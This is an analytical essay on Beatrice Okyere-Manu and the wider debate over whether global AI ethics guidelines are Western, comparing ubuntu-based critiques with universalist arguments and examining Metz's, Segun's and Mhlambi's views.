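# Beatrice Okyere-Manu and the debate over African and Western AI ethics

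## Universal AI ethics guidelines and the charge that they are Western

Beatrice Okyere-Manu is a professor of applied ethics at the University of KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa. She works on environmental ethics, the ethics of technology and African ethics, according to Compassion in World Farming's *Professor Beatrice Okyere-Manu*. She edited the collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021) and argues that Africans should judge technologies from elsewhere by African values.

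Her argument is part of a larger debate about artificial intelligence. From about 2016, companies, governments and international organisations began publishing large numbers of ethical principles for AI. Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022) report in *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives* that the Council of Europe's tracker held at least 470 documents on AI governance by May 2021. The drafters often present their principles as valid in every culture, a view that philosophers call universalism. Critics reply that the principles are in fact Western.

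### Ubuntu and the moral sense of personhood

Many of the African critics start from ubuntu, a southern African moral outlook. People usually summarize it with the saying "a person is a person through other persons", which means that people become fully human through their relations with others. Ubuntu is part of African communitarianism, a wider family of views that gives community a central place in personhood and morality.

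In this tradition, a human being achieves personhood, to a greater or lesser degree, by living well with others. In *Community in African Moral-Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz (2024) illustrates this with an everyday expression recorded by the South African theologian Desmond Tutu. To praise someone highly, people say that he or she "has ubuntu", meaning that the person is generous, hospitable, friendly, caring and compassionate. A neighbour who feeds other people's children without being asked would earn that praise, while a recluse would not, however brilliant.

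African philosophers disagree about how someone earns personhood. On one common reading, the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that people earn it by following their community's norms. Critics object that some communities expect everyone to have children, so on this reading an infertile person could never become a complete person. Metz prefers the version he finds in Tutu, in which people earn personhood by relating to others cooperatively and helpfully, because anyone can do that.

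Communitarian ethics differs from Western ethics even on why anybody deserves moral treatment. Followers of Immanuel Kant point to a person's capacity to reason and choose. Utilitarians, for whom the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, point to the capacity for pleasure and pain. Both capacities are internal to the individual, which is what Metz means by individualism. Communitarian thinkers point instead to relationships, or to the ability to form them. Metz cautions that communitarianism is "African" roughly as baseball is American, so Africans may reject it and outsiders may accept it.

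### The case for one set of principles

The best-known evidence for universalism is a survey from ETH Zurich. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched the web and existing link collections for ethical guidelines on AI until April 2019, and coded the principles in the 84 documents they found. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. Private companies wrote 19 of the documents and government agencies 18, with universities, professional societies, a union federation and a political party among the other issuers. If bodies with such different interests keep arriving at the same five principles, perhaps those principles are not specific to any one region. South Africa fits the pattern. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022), which compares principles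 by country, lists fairness, inclusiveness, safety, privacy, responsibility and human rights for South Africa, all of which would be unremarkable in European guidelines.

Human rights support the universalist position better than a count of documents does, because states have accepted them by treaty. The preamble to UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) cites many such treaties, including the two international covenants of 1966 and the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child. Rights language is African as well as Western, and it can express communal values. African governments wrote their own human rights treaty in 1981, the African or "Banjul" Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. As Metz points out, it gives rights to whole peoples, such as a right to resist domination, and calls the family the "natural unit and basis of society".

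African states were also among the 193 member states that, by UNESCO's account, adopted the UNESCO text by acclamation. The text is voluntary, and its stated aim is to provide "a universal framework of values, principles and actions" to guide national law and policy. A South African philosopher, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of the University of Pretoria, chaired the group of 24 experts who drafted it, as Engineering News reported in *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. In an interview given during the drafting, which the Rathenau Instituut published as *‘Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept’*, she said the group had added a value first called "living in harmony". It took the idea of interconnectedness from ubuntu and the idea of harmony with nature from Latin America and Asia. UNESCO lists "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies"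 as one of the four values in the final text.

There is also a practical argument for universal guidelines, which comes from one of their critics. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu* (2020), the Dutch researcher Dorine van Norren doubts that regional rules would be enough for Africa, since companies elsewhere make so much of the technology. A shared code might have some influence on a firm in California, where a purely African one has little.

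Critics make three separate charges against this case. They say that Africans were largely absent when others wrote the guidelines, that the guidelines' concepts assume an individualist picture of the person, and that people use the same words to mean different things. Writers often combine these charges, but each needs its own evidence.

### Who wrote the guidelines

Jobin and colleagues found no document that an African or South American country had issued on its own; those continents were represented only through international bodies. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) later covered a larger set of 200 documents, most of them from two public repositories and the rest from web searches.

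| | Jobin and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 84 | 200 |
| Languages | English, German, French, Italian, Greek | English, Portuguese, Spanish, French, German, Chinese |
| United States | 20 (23.8%) | 58 (29%) |
| United Kingdom | 14 (16.7%) | 24 (12%) |
| African countries | 0 | under 4.5% together with South America and Oceania |

In the larger sample, about two thirds of the documents come from Western Europe and North America, and fewer than nine come from Africa, South America and Oceania combined.

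The language limits matter, but they can hardly explain the whole gap, since many African governments publish in English, French or Portuguese. The documents' dates are a bigger problem. Of Corrêa and colleagues' 200 documents, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, so the later count mostly covers the same wave of publishing as the earlier one, and neither can reflect the AI policies that the African Union and African governments have issued since. Both teams also counted documents by where the issuing organisation is based, which doesn't show where the contributors came from. Corrêa and colleagues note that some professional and non-profit bodies consulted hundreds of participants from around the world.

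There are signs of change at the United Nations, where the Secretary-General's nominees for a new scientific panel on AI came from at least eight African countries, including Nigeria, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Serving on a scientific panel is still not the same as helping to draft ethical principles.

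Africans themselves have given exclusion as only part of the reason they were absent from the drafting. *Forgotten African AI Narratives and the future of AI in Africa* (Eke and Ogoh, 2022) reports on a one-hour online workshop whose 16 participants also blamed weak science education, thin media coverage of AI on the continent and the lack of any shared archive of African AI research. The group was very small, but its answers suggest that inviting Africans to help draft the guidelines would not have solved everything.

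Even if the absence is as complete as the counts suggest, it does not prove that any principle is wrong. Someone who wants to reject a rule against biased hiring software has to find a fault in the rule, not just point out that it came from Brussels. But the absence does weaken the argument from convergence, because 84 documents are not 84 independent judgments if most of them come from a handful of similar countries whose drafters read one another. Roche and colleagues argue that the agreement may simply reflect a shared prevailing culture. Van Norren supplies an example of borrowing in the principles of UNESCO's preparatory study, which closely follow earlier ones from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

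Absence from the debate may also be a wrong in itself, however good the resulting guidelines are. Philosophers call it epistemic injustice when people are wronged as knowers, for example when others leave their concepts and testimony out of a debate that affects them. UNESCO's member states conceded something close to this in the preamble to their Recommendation. They wrote that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate" and expressed concern about the neglect of local knowledge and cultural pluralism, in wording almost identical to Jobin and colleagues'.

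Adoption by 193 states does not fully answer the charge that UNESCO's guidelines are Western, because governments do not necessarily represent their countries' philosophical traditions. During the consultations, Van Norren doubted that UNESCO would hear African philosophers or sages, as opposed to African experts with Western training. Ruttkamp-Bloem's account of how ubuntu entered the text partly answers her, but Ruttkamp-Bloem chaired the drafting and so is not an independent source.

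### Whether the concepts assume an individualist person

A guideline written by Africans could still rest on a Western idea of the person. Van Norren looked for that idea in a preparatory study published in 2019 by COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on science ethics. The study contains twelve general principles for AI. In a table, she set each one beside any European Union and OECD counterparts and added an ubuntu reading.

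COMEST's principle of autonomy is that AI should respect human autonomy "by requiring human control at all times". Van Norren objects that this leaves out the autonomy of the group, for instance a community's power to decide what an AI system is for. In the ubuntu column of her comparison, transparency becomes transparency towards the group, democracy becomes participation and consensus, and "human rights" becomes "human relations", which include relations with ancestors and future generations. Flourishing and responsibility hold up fairly well in the comparison, although she complains that COMEST does not make clear whether it means the flourishing of the individual or of society.

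In the published version of her review, *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (2022), she argues that ubuntu favours openness towards members of the group over individual privacy, yet calls for stronger protection of the group's privacy. A village might expect its members to know about one another's illnesses but still object strongly when a foreign company collects the same information. Individual consent, which Jobin and colleagues grouped with choice and self-determination under "freedom and autonomy", would not settle that objection, because every villager could consent separately without the village making a collective decision.

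Van Norren's work is conceptual, and she calls it exploratory. She surveyed a small literature and interviewed nobody, and the ubuntu column is one scholar's reading of a tradition whose philosophers disagree with each other. She was the Dutch government's coordinator for UNESCO affairs from 2016 to 2020, so she knew the process from inside but did not write as a representative of African opinion. She does show that an alternative reading of each principle is possible and that COMEST did not consider it.

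Okyere-Manu reviewed the preparatory study, which lacked the value of interconnectedness. The Recommendation that followed includes it, but the foundation changed less. The adopted text bases human rights on the dignity of every human being, which the drafters explain as the "intrinsic and equal worth" of each individual, and this is individualism in exactly Metz's sense.

It is less clear that much follows from this. Metz argues that a relational account of dignity condemns murder, torture and ethnic cleansing as extreme ways of subordinating and harming people, so two different pictures of the person can support many of the same rights. Not all Africans in the debate accept the critique, either. Van Norren quotes the development economist Dorothy Gordon, who wanted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to be the "bedrock" of any future document on AI ethics, and reports that a meeting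 in Pretoria of the African Centre of Excellence for Information Ethics also backed the human rights framework. Van Norren replies that Africans interpret rights and duties differently. But Ruttkamp-Bloem, the philosopher who helped bring ubuntu into UNESCO's text, used individualist language to defend Africans when she talked to the Rathenau Instituut about surveillance cameras in Johannesburg. She hoped that more residents would ask what happens to the footage and insist on privacy as "my basic right".

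### The same words with different meanings

The universalists' own evidence shows that principles change meaning from place to place. Jobin and colleagues found that the 84 documents diverged on how to interpret the shared principles, why they matter, whom they concern and how to put them into practice. Corrêa and colleagues cite an example from earlier work by Fjeld and colleagues. A Chinese white paper of 2018 allowed AI to gather information beyond what people had consented to share, while an Indian strategy paper wanted a mass awareness campaign to make consent meaningful. Both documents endorse privacy, and neither comes from Africa. Most of the divergent documents in Jobin and colleagues' study come from Europe and North America, so variation in meaning is not in itself a gap between the West and everyone else.

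In the most direct test so far, *Lost in Translation* (August 2026), Oguine, Oguine and colleagues identified 62 people who knew both AI and a particular cultural setting well. Seventeen agreed to take part, and 14 completed interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. Five of the 14 were from Africa (two from Nigeria and one each from Kenya, Zambia and Ghana), and the whole group came from ten countries. The interviewers asked them to define five values (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) "based on your cultural context".

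Participants kept the values but gave them other meanings, which Oguine and colleagues call "translation gaps". They understood fairness as access and representation, and one said that "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". They saw transparency as a reason to trust, as in the case of farmers who grew uneasy about sharing their data because no one could explain how a system predicted rain. They saw privacy as something that families and communities hold together. The African participants were often blunter about power. The Ghanaian participant complained that companies moderate nudity by "their own rules" and disregard local law, and the Zambian participant complained that things are judged good or bad by whether they match Western values.

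Fourteen participants cannot represent ten countries, and Oguine and colleagues describe the results as situated interpretations that they do not intend to generalise. The question also asked people to define fairness "based on your cultural context", which probably led them to emphasise whatever is distinctive about that context. Only one participant came from the United States and one from France, so the study has no real comparison group, and a reader cannot tell whether 14 engineers in Ohio would have given similar answers.

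Two of the reinterpretations in *Lost in Translation* were already present in the guidelines. When Jobin and colleagues coded 84 mostly Western documents, they filed "access and distribution" under justice and fairness, and they found guidelines that value transparency because it fosters trust or that ask for explanations in non-technical terms. A universalist can easily accept these reinterpretations by saying that they apply a common principle locally, and UNESCO's text allows for this by calling for a "contextual assessment" wherever principles are in tension.

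Collective privacy is harder for universal guidelines to accommodate. One participant told Oguine and colleagues that privacy laws "only recognize the individual", while privacy in the participant's own community includes the collective. Applying such laws flexibly does not solve the problem, because a law that gives rights only to individuals gives a community no right to refuse. This is the critics' strongest point, and it combines their complaints about hidden meanings and individualism. The interview evidence for it is thin, though. Both quotations about collective privacy that Oguine and colleagues print come from this participant, who is not one of the five Africans and was talking about Māori families. The critics still depend on philosophical argument for an African version of the claim.

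## Okyere-Manu's case for judging technology by African values

Okyere-Manu's own case is also philosophical, and little of it is about AI as such. It rests mainly on three works from 2021: the collection she edited, her chapter in it on sex robots, and *African Ethics and Online Communities* (Morgan and Okyere-Manu, 2021), written with Stephen Nkansah Morgan of the University of Ghana. Her later piece, *The Place of the African Relational and Moral Theory of Ubuntu* (2023), includes artificial intelligence and big data in its full title. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists it in an online citation library without its text or place of publication. The title alone does not show what she argued, so the evidence for her position comes from the 2021 works.

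### The 2021 volume

Okyere-Manu's volume has 16 chapters in six parts and opens with her introduction, "Charting an African Perspective of Technological Innovation". The parts cover the Fourth Industrial Revolution (a common name for the current wave of AI, robotics and networked devices), African values and technology in general, sexual relations, human relationships, bioethics and religion. One chapter is about teenagers in virtual space and another is about the mainline churches of Zimbabwe. Only one chapter has AI in its title, and in it Metz argues that AI should not maximise utility.

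According to the publisher's summary, the thesis of *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* is that certain technologies have benefited Africans but conflict with African ethical values because their makers designed them "in and for a different setting".

The thesis does not require rejecting technology. The subtitle of one chapter, *The Use of Sex Selection Reproductive Technology in Traditional African Societies* (2021), includes the phrase "a case for its adaptation". The neighbouring chapter, *Assisted Reproductive Technologies and Indigenous Akan Ethics* (2021), considers fertility treatment through the ethics of the Akan people of Ghana. Between them, the contributors accept that such treatment can bring joy to childless couples and note that the Akan already had their own remedies, such as traditional adoption. Nothing shows that Okyere-Manu shares all of these views.

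### The argument

She nowhere sets her reasoning out as a formal proof, but the work of 2021 supports an argument with four steps:

1. Africa uses far more new technology than it produces.
2. Designers build their own assumptions and values into what they make.
3. Some imported technologies therefore conflict with values that Africans hold.
4. African ethics should therefore help to judge those technologies and to shape how Africans use them.

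In her chapter on sex robots, Okyere-Manu describes Africa as an eager consumer of new technologies but a minor producer of them. This is hard to dispute but proves little by itself, because most countries import their phones and few people think that this alone endangers their morals.

So a lot depends on whether designs carry values, and Okyere-Manu says less about this than one would like. Samuel Segun, a researcher based in South Africa, is more direct. In *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (2024), he writes that AI is not value-neutral, because it embodies assumptions about how the world works. He argues that when developers in rich countries sell AI to Africa, they also export their own societies' value systems, whether they mean to or not.

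That claim has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that a design fixes its users' values, so an individualist product makes them individualists. The weak version is that a design only makes some ways of living easier and others harder. For example, a messaging app that lets people leave a group with one tap makes leaving easy, but it does not stop the members from looking after each other. Okyere-Manu needs the weak version because her paper with Morgan depends on the idea that Africans can put imported technology to communal use, which would be impossible if a design fixed its users' values.

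The weak version also explains why the conclusion has two halves. People can shape the use of a technology that leaves room for African values, and online communities are her example of this. If a technology leaves no room for those values, people can only decide whether to accept it. Sex robots come close to this second case.

### Sex robots

In her chapter, Okyere-Manu asks which features of African culture sex robots might compromise. Edmund Ugar, a philosopher at the University of Johannesburg, has written the most detailed discussion of the chapter by another scholar. In *Sex Robots and the Objectification of the Human Body*, Ugar (2023) follows the philosopher John Danaher in defining a sex robot as a machine that looks, moves and behaves like a human and has enough artificial intelligence to process information from its surroundings. An early model was shown in Las Vegas in 2010 in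 a female version, Roxxxy, and a male one, Rocky, priced at $2,995 for silver and $9,995 for gold.

On Ugar's account, Okyere-Manu presents the robots as a dilemma. Africans live in a technologically connected world and want to take part in it, but their cultural practices keep them from some of what it offers. In this case the practices concern sex. Indigenous communities treat it as private, expect it to happen between two consenting human adults, and see children as its main purpose. As an example of this privacy, Ugar says that people do not name sexual body parts in public and use metaphors if they have to discuss sex.

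Drawing on Moyo, another writer on the subject, Ugar argues that a few wealthy people in the region could afford a Roxxxy and that Africans returning from abroad could bring the robots with them.

The norm of privacy gives very little reason to object to the robots. A man who uses a robot alone at home has kept the matter private, and Ugar concedes in a footnote that European, American and Asian cultures also treat sex as private. The expectation that sex involves two human adults does exclude robots, but it more or less restates the conclusion, because anyone who doubts that sex with a machine is wrong will also doubt that sex must always involve two humans.

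The remaining norm, procreation, excludes too much. Taken strictly, it would also count against couples who use contraception, are past childbearing age or are of the same sex. Menkiti's critics made a similar complaint on behalf of infertile people. The norm is also not distinctively African, since Ugar names Immanuel Kant among the thinkers who held it.

Ugar shares Okyere-Manu's view that sex robots strain African values, but he does not fully accept the procreation norm. He objects that it excludes all but heterosexual relationships, and writes that "African thinking should be revised in this regard". He also thinks that she and Moyo overlooked a more basic problem. He says sex is important because the people who have it are important, and in the African thought he draws on, the human person and body are sacred and have dignity. In his view, it is therefore wrong to build an object of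 sexual fantasy as a complete likeness of a human being.

This is an improvement because it gives a reason that an outsider can weigh, but it also has a gap. Ugar fears that people who get used to treating a humanlike robot as an object may start to treat their partners the same way, and he admits that he has no empirical evidence for this.

### Online communities

Okyere-Manu is much more welcoming towards online communities. She and Morgan write that the technologies behind them "need not be regarded as a danger" and can even strengthen African values if people make a deliberate effort. They are responding to Noah Abanyam, who complained in 2013 that Western technologies had helped to erode esteemed African cultural values, and they grant that he has a point about some technologies. They call their proposal virtual communitarianism, meaning an online community that adopts the essential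 features of traditional African communitarianism in its outlook and practice.

Morgan and Okyere-Manu's argument depends on what counts as a community, and they take their definition from the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye. He defines a community as a group of people who are linked by personal bonds, which need not be biological, who share goals, values and interests, and who think of themselves primarily as members of the group. He contrasts this with an association, in which individuals make a contract because their interests happen to coincide. Morgan and Okyere-Manu note that Gyekye's definition does not mention a place. In principle, a group whose members have never met in person can therefore satisfy it.

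Morgan and Okyere-Manu then argue that members of an online group have an even stronger reason than villagers to work for the common good. People are born into a village, but they choose an online group because its purpose appeals to them, and by joining they show that they are willing to promote its interests. Their shared interests imply shared values, which create obligations to the other members. People online also need such values because they face bullying, hate speech, stalking, identity theft and impersonation. They conclude that online groups should cultivate solidarity, cooperation and shared responsibility.

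Virtual communitarianism, as Morgan and Okyere-Manu describe it, would place specific demands on the members of an online group. If former pupils of a school in Kumasi ran a WhatsApp group, for example, they would contribute money when the group needed it, perhaps every month, and help members who were in trouble. The group would condemn selfishness, and it would expose and admonish members who were lazy or constantly begged. Morgan and Okyere-Manu accept that this would take time, because the trust that holds a community together has to grow out of shared experience.

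The step from choice to commitment is the weakest part of the argument. Morgan and Okyere-Manu observe that online groups are easier to leave as well as to join. A member who finds the monthly contribution annoying can leave, whereas a villager who left would lose neighbours and perhaps a livelihood. A group that people join because it suits their interests also looks a lot like the association that Gyekye contrasts with a community. He requires members to share "an overall way of life", while what members of most alumni groups share is a school. The best reply is that virtual communitarianism describes what an online group could become, and that some groups will develop in this way. But the paper is a theoretical analysis of existing literature and does not examine any group that has done so.

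Morgan and Okyere-Manu are also inconsistent about how much a community may ask of its members. They set out three positions among African philosophers. Radical communitarians such as Menkiti put the community first, moderates such as Gyekye give the community and the individual equal moral standing, and Bernard Matolino's "limited communitarianism" puts the individual first. They decline to choose between these positions, arguing that traditional African societies emphasise group bonding and an active community life on all three. Yet a few pages later they do choose, writing that their theory "must stress group interest over that of the individual". This goes against Gyekye, whose definition of community they rely on.

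It matters in practice, because a group that publicly exposes and admonishes its lazy members might do some of the online bullying that the proposal is supposed to cure. Being able to leave easily protects members from a group that asks too much, but only by weakening the bond that the theory is meant to strengthen.

Morgan and Okyere-Manu limit their proposal to communities that members start and manage themselves. They exclude communities that organisations sponsor, and say that the theory may not apply directly to a group that a business runs to find customers or advertise its products. This is sensible, since nobody owes solidarity to a company's marketing page. But they expect members to meet on platforms such as WhatsApp, Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, all of which belong to companies. The former pupils may run their own group, but the company designs the software, writes the rules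 and handles the data. The worry about technologies from a different setting was about design, yet Morgan and Okyere-Manu write almost nothing about design in the paper and instead ask users to behave better on whatever platform the company has built.

### Segun on profit

Segun fills some of this gap by writing about the companies. He argues that AI puts at risk both African communitarianism, which he grounds in relationships, and human dignity, which he grounds in personhood. He sees the profit motive as the main threat. Businesses adopt AI to cut costs or raise revenue, usually measure the return in money, and often treat ethics as an afterthought. His examples include firms that extract data from Africans without their informed consent or pay poor wages to workers in developing countries who label the images used to train self-driving cars. He says that being at one with a community is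 supposed to bring mutual prosperity, which is incompatible with exploitation.

Segun's explanation of the conflict differs from Okyere-Manu's more than their shared vocabulary suggests. If the trouble comes from designing a technology "in and for a different setting", then African designers could fix much of it. If it comes from the pursuit of profit, a company in Lagos that underpays its data labellers does the same wrong as one in San Francisco. Segun does not blame profit alone, since he also says that AI from rich countries carries those countries' values. But his examples of exploitation are convincing regardless of who designed the system, whereas an argument from the product's origin depends on where it was designed.

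Segun is also more open about his assumptions. He writes that an argument like his assumes that AI could put ethical values at risk and that the values "are worth defending". Okyere-Manu's argument needs both assumptions too. Segun proposes to support the second by showing how central the values are to ethical systems in sub-Saharan Africa. That shows how much would change if the values disappeared, but not that the change would be for the worse, since every society has had central values that its descendants were glad to lose.

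### Which values to keep

Okyere-Manu's work contains the beginnings of an answer, because she and Morgan do not endorse every traditional value. They want online communities to adopt "progressive" African communitarian values, or, in their conclusion, "sound and positive" ones. The traditional values they quote from the scholar H. W. Kinoti include honesty and generosity, but also respect for authority and fear of supernatural realities. By the end of the paper, the values they describe as easily transferable are solidarity, cooperation and shared responsibility, and they do not comment on the omission of fear of the supernatural.

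Morgan and Okyere-Manu never say what makes a value progressive, but their reasons for the three they endorse suggest a test. These values build trust, give members a sense of belonging and move people to relieve each other's suffering. They also cite Gyekye's view that a communitarian society aims at the common good, which benefits everyone. By this test, a traditional value deserves to be kept if it serves the good of all the members, whatever its age. The test is reasonable, and it is the best reply Okyere-Manu's texts allow to the charge that she mistakes custom for morality.

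But her chapter on sex robots has difficulty meeting this test. A norm that sex is mainly for having children does not obviously serve childless or gay members of the community. To pass, the case against the robots would have to show that they damage people's relationships. Ugar mentions the worry that users may neglect others in their community and withdraw from social life, which is a serious matter for anyone who accepts ubuntu. An argument based on this worry would be more African in substance than one about procreation, and more persuasive to outsiders. It would also depend on how people behave once they own a robot, and it might permit the robots for a single person with many friends.

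Someone still has to apply the test. Morgan and Okyere-Manu point out that members of online groups can debate and vote directly, so they could presumably decide which values to adopt. Inherited norms are harder to settle this way. Ugar writes that in sub-Saharan African culture the community decides what is best for the individual, including in sexual matters, but the people whom a norm harms may have the least say in its decisions. Scholars who agree about the importance of relationships also reach different verdicts. Segun thinks that a relational ethic could admit care robots, robot nannies and "possibly sex robots" to the circle of beings that deserve moral consideration, which is very different from treating such machines as a threat to African culture.

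Okyere-Manu's defenders can fairly say that both sides should have to justify their values. If designs carry values, somebody's values will shape the technology that Africans use, and designers in California did not have to justify theirs before releasing their products. African values therefore deserve as much consideration as any others. This does not show that they should prevail when they conflict with the designers' values, which Okyere-Manu would need to argue value by value.

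### Reception

Ugar is the clearest case of a scholar who builds on her work. He cites her for the claims that Africans regard sex as private and mainly for procreation, and for the dilemma that imported technology creates. Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chaired the drafting of UNESCO's Recommendation, endorsed the 2021 volume as the kind of work that will get African voices heard in the global conversation about AI. Ezra Chitando of the University of Zimbabwe also recommended it, for how its contributors address the tension between old and new. Chitando, a close colleague, later edited a handbook on ubuntu and inequality with Okyere-Manu and two others, which links ubuntu to the United Nations' development goals. Sharma (2025) reviewed the handbook in *Citizenship Utopias in the Global South*.

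Compassion in World Farming notes that Okyere-Manu received a 2019 award for being among the 30 most published humanities researchers at her university, and lists other books she has edited on indigenous knowledge and development ethics. Her influence on AI ethics is harder to find. Three years after her volume appeared, Segun wrote that there was "little to nothing" in the literature on what AI means for African ethical values.

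## How Metz, Mhlambi and Gwagwa argue for African values in AI ethics

Three other writers have argued about AI in more detail than Okyere-Manu has. Thaddeus Metz is a philosopher at the University of Pretoria. Sabelo Mhlambi is a software engineer and researcher who founded Bhala, a start-up for AI in African languages, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Sabelo Mhlambi*. Arthur Gwagwa works at Utrecht University's Ethics Institute. All three value community, but Metz objects to a rule for making decisions, Mhlambi to an idea of what a person is, and Gwagwa to the exclusion of Africans from AI's benefits and from the debate about AI.

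### Metz against maximising utility

Metz set out his general moral theory in his 2022 book *A Relational Moral Theory*. Felix Mofolo, in *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory*, quotes its central principle that an act is right if and only if it respects individuals because of "their capacity to be a party to harmonious ways of relating". To relate harmoniously, or in a friendly way, is to identify with other people and show solidarity with them.

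Under Metz's principle, people should respect the capacity for friendship rather than produce as much friendship as possible. If producing friendship were the goal, someone could justify sacrificing a lonely man to save a popular one. On Metz's principle, the lonely man matters just as much, because he could still be a friend or be befriended. Mofolo reports that Metz would also give moral status to non-humans, such as Martians, if they could form communal relationships.

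Metz's argument about AI does not depend on this principle. In his chapter for Okyere-Manu's volume, he argues against the utilitarian view that programmers should build machines to produce the most well-being. He thinks this view is dominant among people who write about programming self-driving cars, weapons and care robots. He understands its appeal, since it counts everyone's interests equally and uses quantities that a programmer could in principle code. But he rejects it for four reasons.

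Metz begins with human dignity, which African thinkers have usually traced either to vital force, an imperceptible energy from God, or to a person's relationships. He does not need to choose, because on both views nobody may treat a person merely as a means to a greater good. He imagines a self-driving car with two critically injured passengers, who will die unless the car runs down a pedestrian to reach the hospital in time. Respect for the pedestrian's dignity forbids this, even though it would save more lives.

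A utilitarian could reply that such a car would do more harm than good, because people would be afraid to walk near roads. Metz answers a similar reply about a sheriff who frames and executes an innocent man to stop a mob from killing two others. He stipulates that nobody finds out. This assumption is less plausible for cars, because a manufacturer would install the same program in thousands of them and the public would notice. Utilitarians can therefore often agree with Metz about what the car should do, but they cannot accept his reason, which is that the killing would wrong the pedestrian even if everything else turned out for the best.

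Metz then turns to group rights, such as a people's right to resist domination. In his example, foreign powers enslave a small African people and make them dig minerals for foreign economies. If enough foreigners benefit, a weapon that maximised utility would fight for the enslavers, whereas a just weapon would help the enslaved. The verdict is hard to dispute, but the example doesn't isolate group rights, because slavery also violates each individual's dignity. A better test would be a harm that falls mainly on the group, such as the disappearance of a language that each speaker gave up willingly.

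Of Metz's reasons, the principle of "family first" conflicts most directly with utilitarianism. He writes that a home robot should be hospitable to visitors, but by default it should save its owner's mother before a visitor who isn't close to the family. Traditionally, this priority rested on blood ties, but Metz says that thinkers now more often base it on a long or close history of communal life, so it can extend to colleagues or to a doctor's long-standing patient.

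In a hypothetical case, a flood has cut off a house, and the family's robot has only one course of an antibiotic. The owner's mother and a visitor have the same infection, and each will die without the drug.

| | Chance that the drug works | Good years gained if it works | Expected good years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother, aged 72 | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| Visitor, aged 40 | 80% | 30 | 24 |

A robot that maximises utility treats the visitor, because that saves 24 expected years and treating the mother saves only 6. If the robot puts family first, it treats the mother and saves 18 fewer expected years. To get that result by weighting the years, a programmer would have to count each of the mother's years as worth more than four of the visitor's.

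Metz seems willing to accept results like this, since he notes that the calculation may go against a mother who is "old and sick". But he does not say how much priority she should get. Family cannot always come first, because the robot would then treat her headache before the visitor's heart attack. The priority also depends on who owns the machine. The robot in the flooded house belongs to her child, but a public hospital's allocation system does not belong to any one family. Metz calls it "patently unjust" for officials to spend public resources on their own families, so the principle suits a home robot much better than a health ministry.

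Metz's remaining reason is that utilitarianism can forbid generosity. If a hungry mother would benefit more from a meal than her hungry son, a utilitarian must tell her to eat it. Metz thinks she may give it to him, and that a parent may likewise set a care robot to rescue a sick child first in a fire. This is a good argument for letting owners choose such settings, but it does not establish what default a programmer should set.

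Not all of these ideas are distinctively African. Metz takes the sheriff example from the American philosopher Robert Nozick and credits two Anglo-American philosophers with the point about self-sacrifice. He also concedes that Kantians accept both dignity and self-sacrifice, which leaves group rights and putting family first as the reasons that might also count against Kant. The overlap does not trouble him, because he is not a relativist. He writes that majorities can be wrong about morality, as nineteenth-century Americans were about slavery. He draws on African ethics because he thinks outsiders can probably learn something from any long-standing tradition.

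### Whether Metz's theory is African

Some critics think Metz's general theory leaves out too much of African thought. Mofolo, who studied at Arrupe Jesuit University in Harare, describes a moral world that includes God, deities and ancestors who guide the living. In this world, people who disobey the ancestors may suffer sickness or disaster. He gives the example of totemism, the belief that a clan has a spiritual kinship with an animal or plant. A person whose totem is a goat must not eat or ridicule goats. Metz's theory might also protect the goat, but not on the basis of its kinship with the clan.

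According to Mofolo, Metz replies that he left out metaphysical and religious claims on purpose because they are controversial and impractical. He wants a theory that people can also defend outside Africa. He says it is still African because it builds on ideas that have long been prominent south of the Sahara, even if people in China have held similar ones. Mofolo largely agrees, and concludes that the omission does not make religion irrelevant to African morality.

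In *How not to ground an African moral theory*, Flikschuh (2025) makes the sharper objection that Metz derives people's moral status from a property they have, even though he holds that no moral conclusion follows from premises about what exists. Flikschuh counts this derivation as metaphysics and asks whether Metz is rejecting metaphysics in general or only the African kind. Metz could answer that people can observe a capacity for friendship but not an ancestor's displeasure. That would be a reason to prefer his starting point, but it would not explain why the capacity deserves respect. The objection applies less to his chapter on AI, because there he leaves open what gives people their dignity.

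Metz and Okyere-Manu agree that technology should be judged partly by African ethics. But Okyere-Manu asks whether imported products fit the practices of particular communities, while Metz tests a general rule against imaginary cases and accepts that a community's values can be mistaken. He wants programmers to build machines differently, whereas her remedy depends more on which technologies Africans accept and how they use them.

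### Mhlambi on rationality

Mhlambi argues that the problem with AI starts before any programming, with the traditional Western view that rationality is what makes someone a person. In *From Rationality to Relationality*, a 2020 discussion paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy that The Living Library excerpts, he argues that AI depends on this view and that the view has always excluded people.

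Mhlambi argues that Europeans treated reason as the mark of a person and denied that Africans and indigenous peoples were rational, which gave them an excuse to subjugate those peoples. In his account, the same outlook shaped economies, political systems and hierarchies of race and sex, and these in turn shaped the data that AI systems learn from. The founders of AI set out to build computers that were like humans in being "rational and autonomous", as he puts it in a talk abstract for the University of Toronto's *Ethics of AI in Context*. When a machine copies an old pattern of discrimination, its apparent rationality makes this harder to see.

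In an interview, BU Today's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*, he gave the example of systems that recommend criminal sentences. They tend to overestimate how likely African Americans are to reoffend, because the judges who gave the earlier sentences were biased. In a later interview, Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), he said that people who assume a machine is logical can use it to justify refusing someone a job or a loan, and feel almost free of responsibility.

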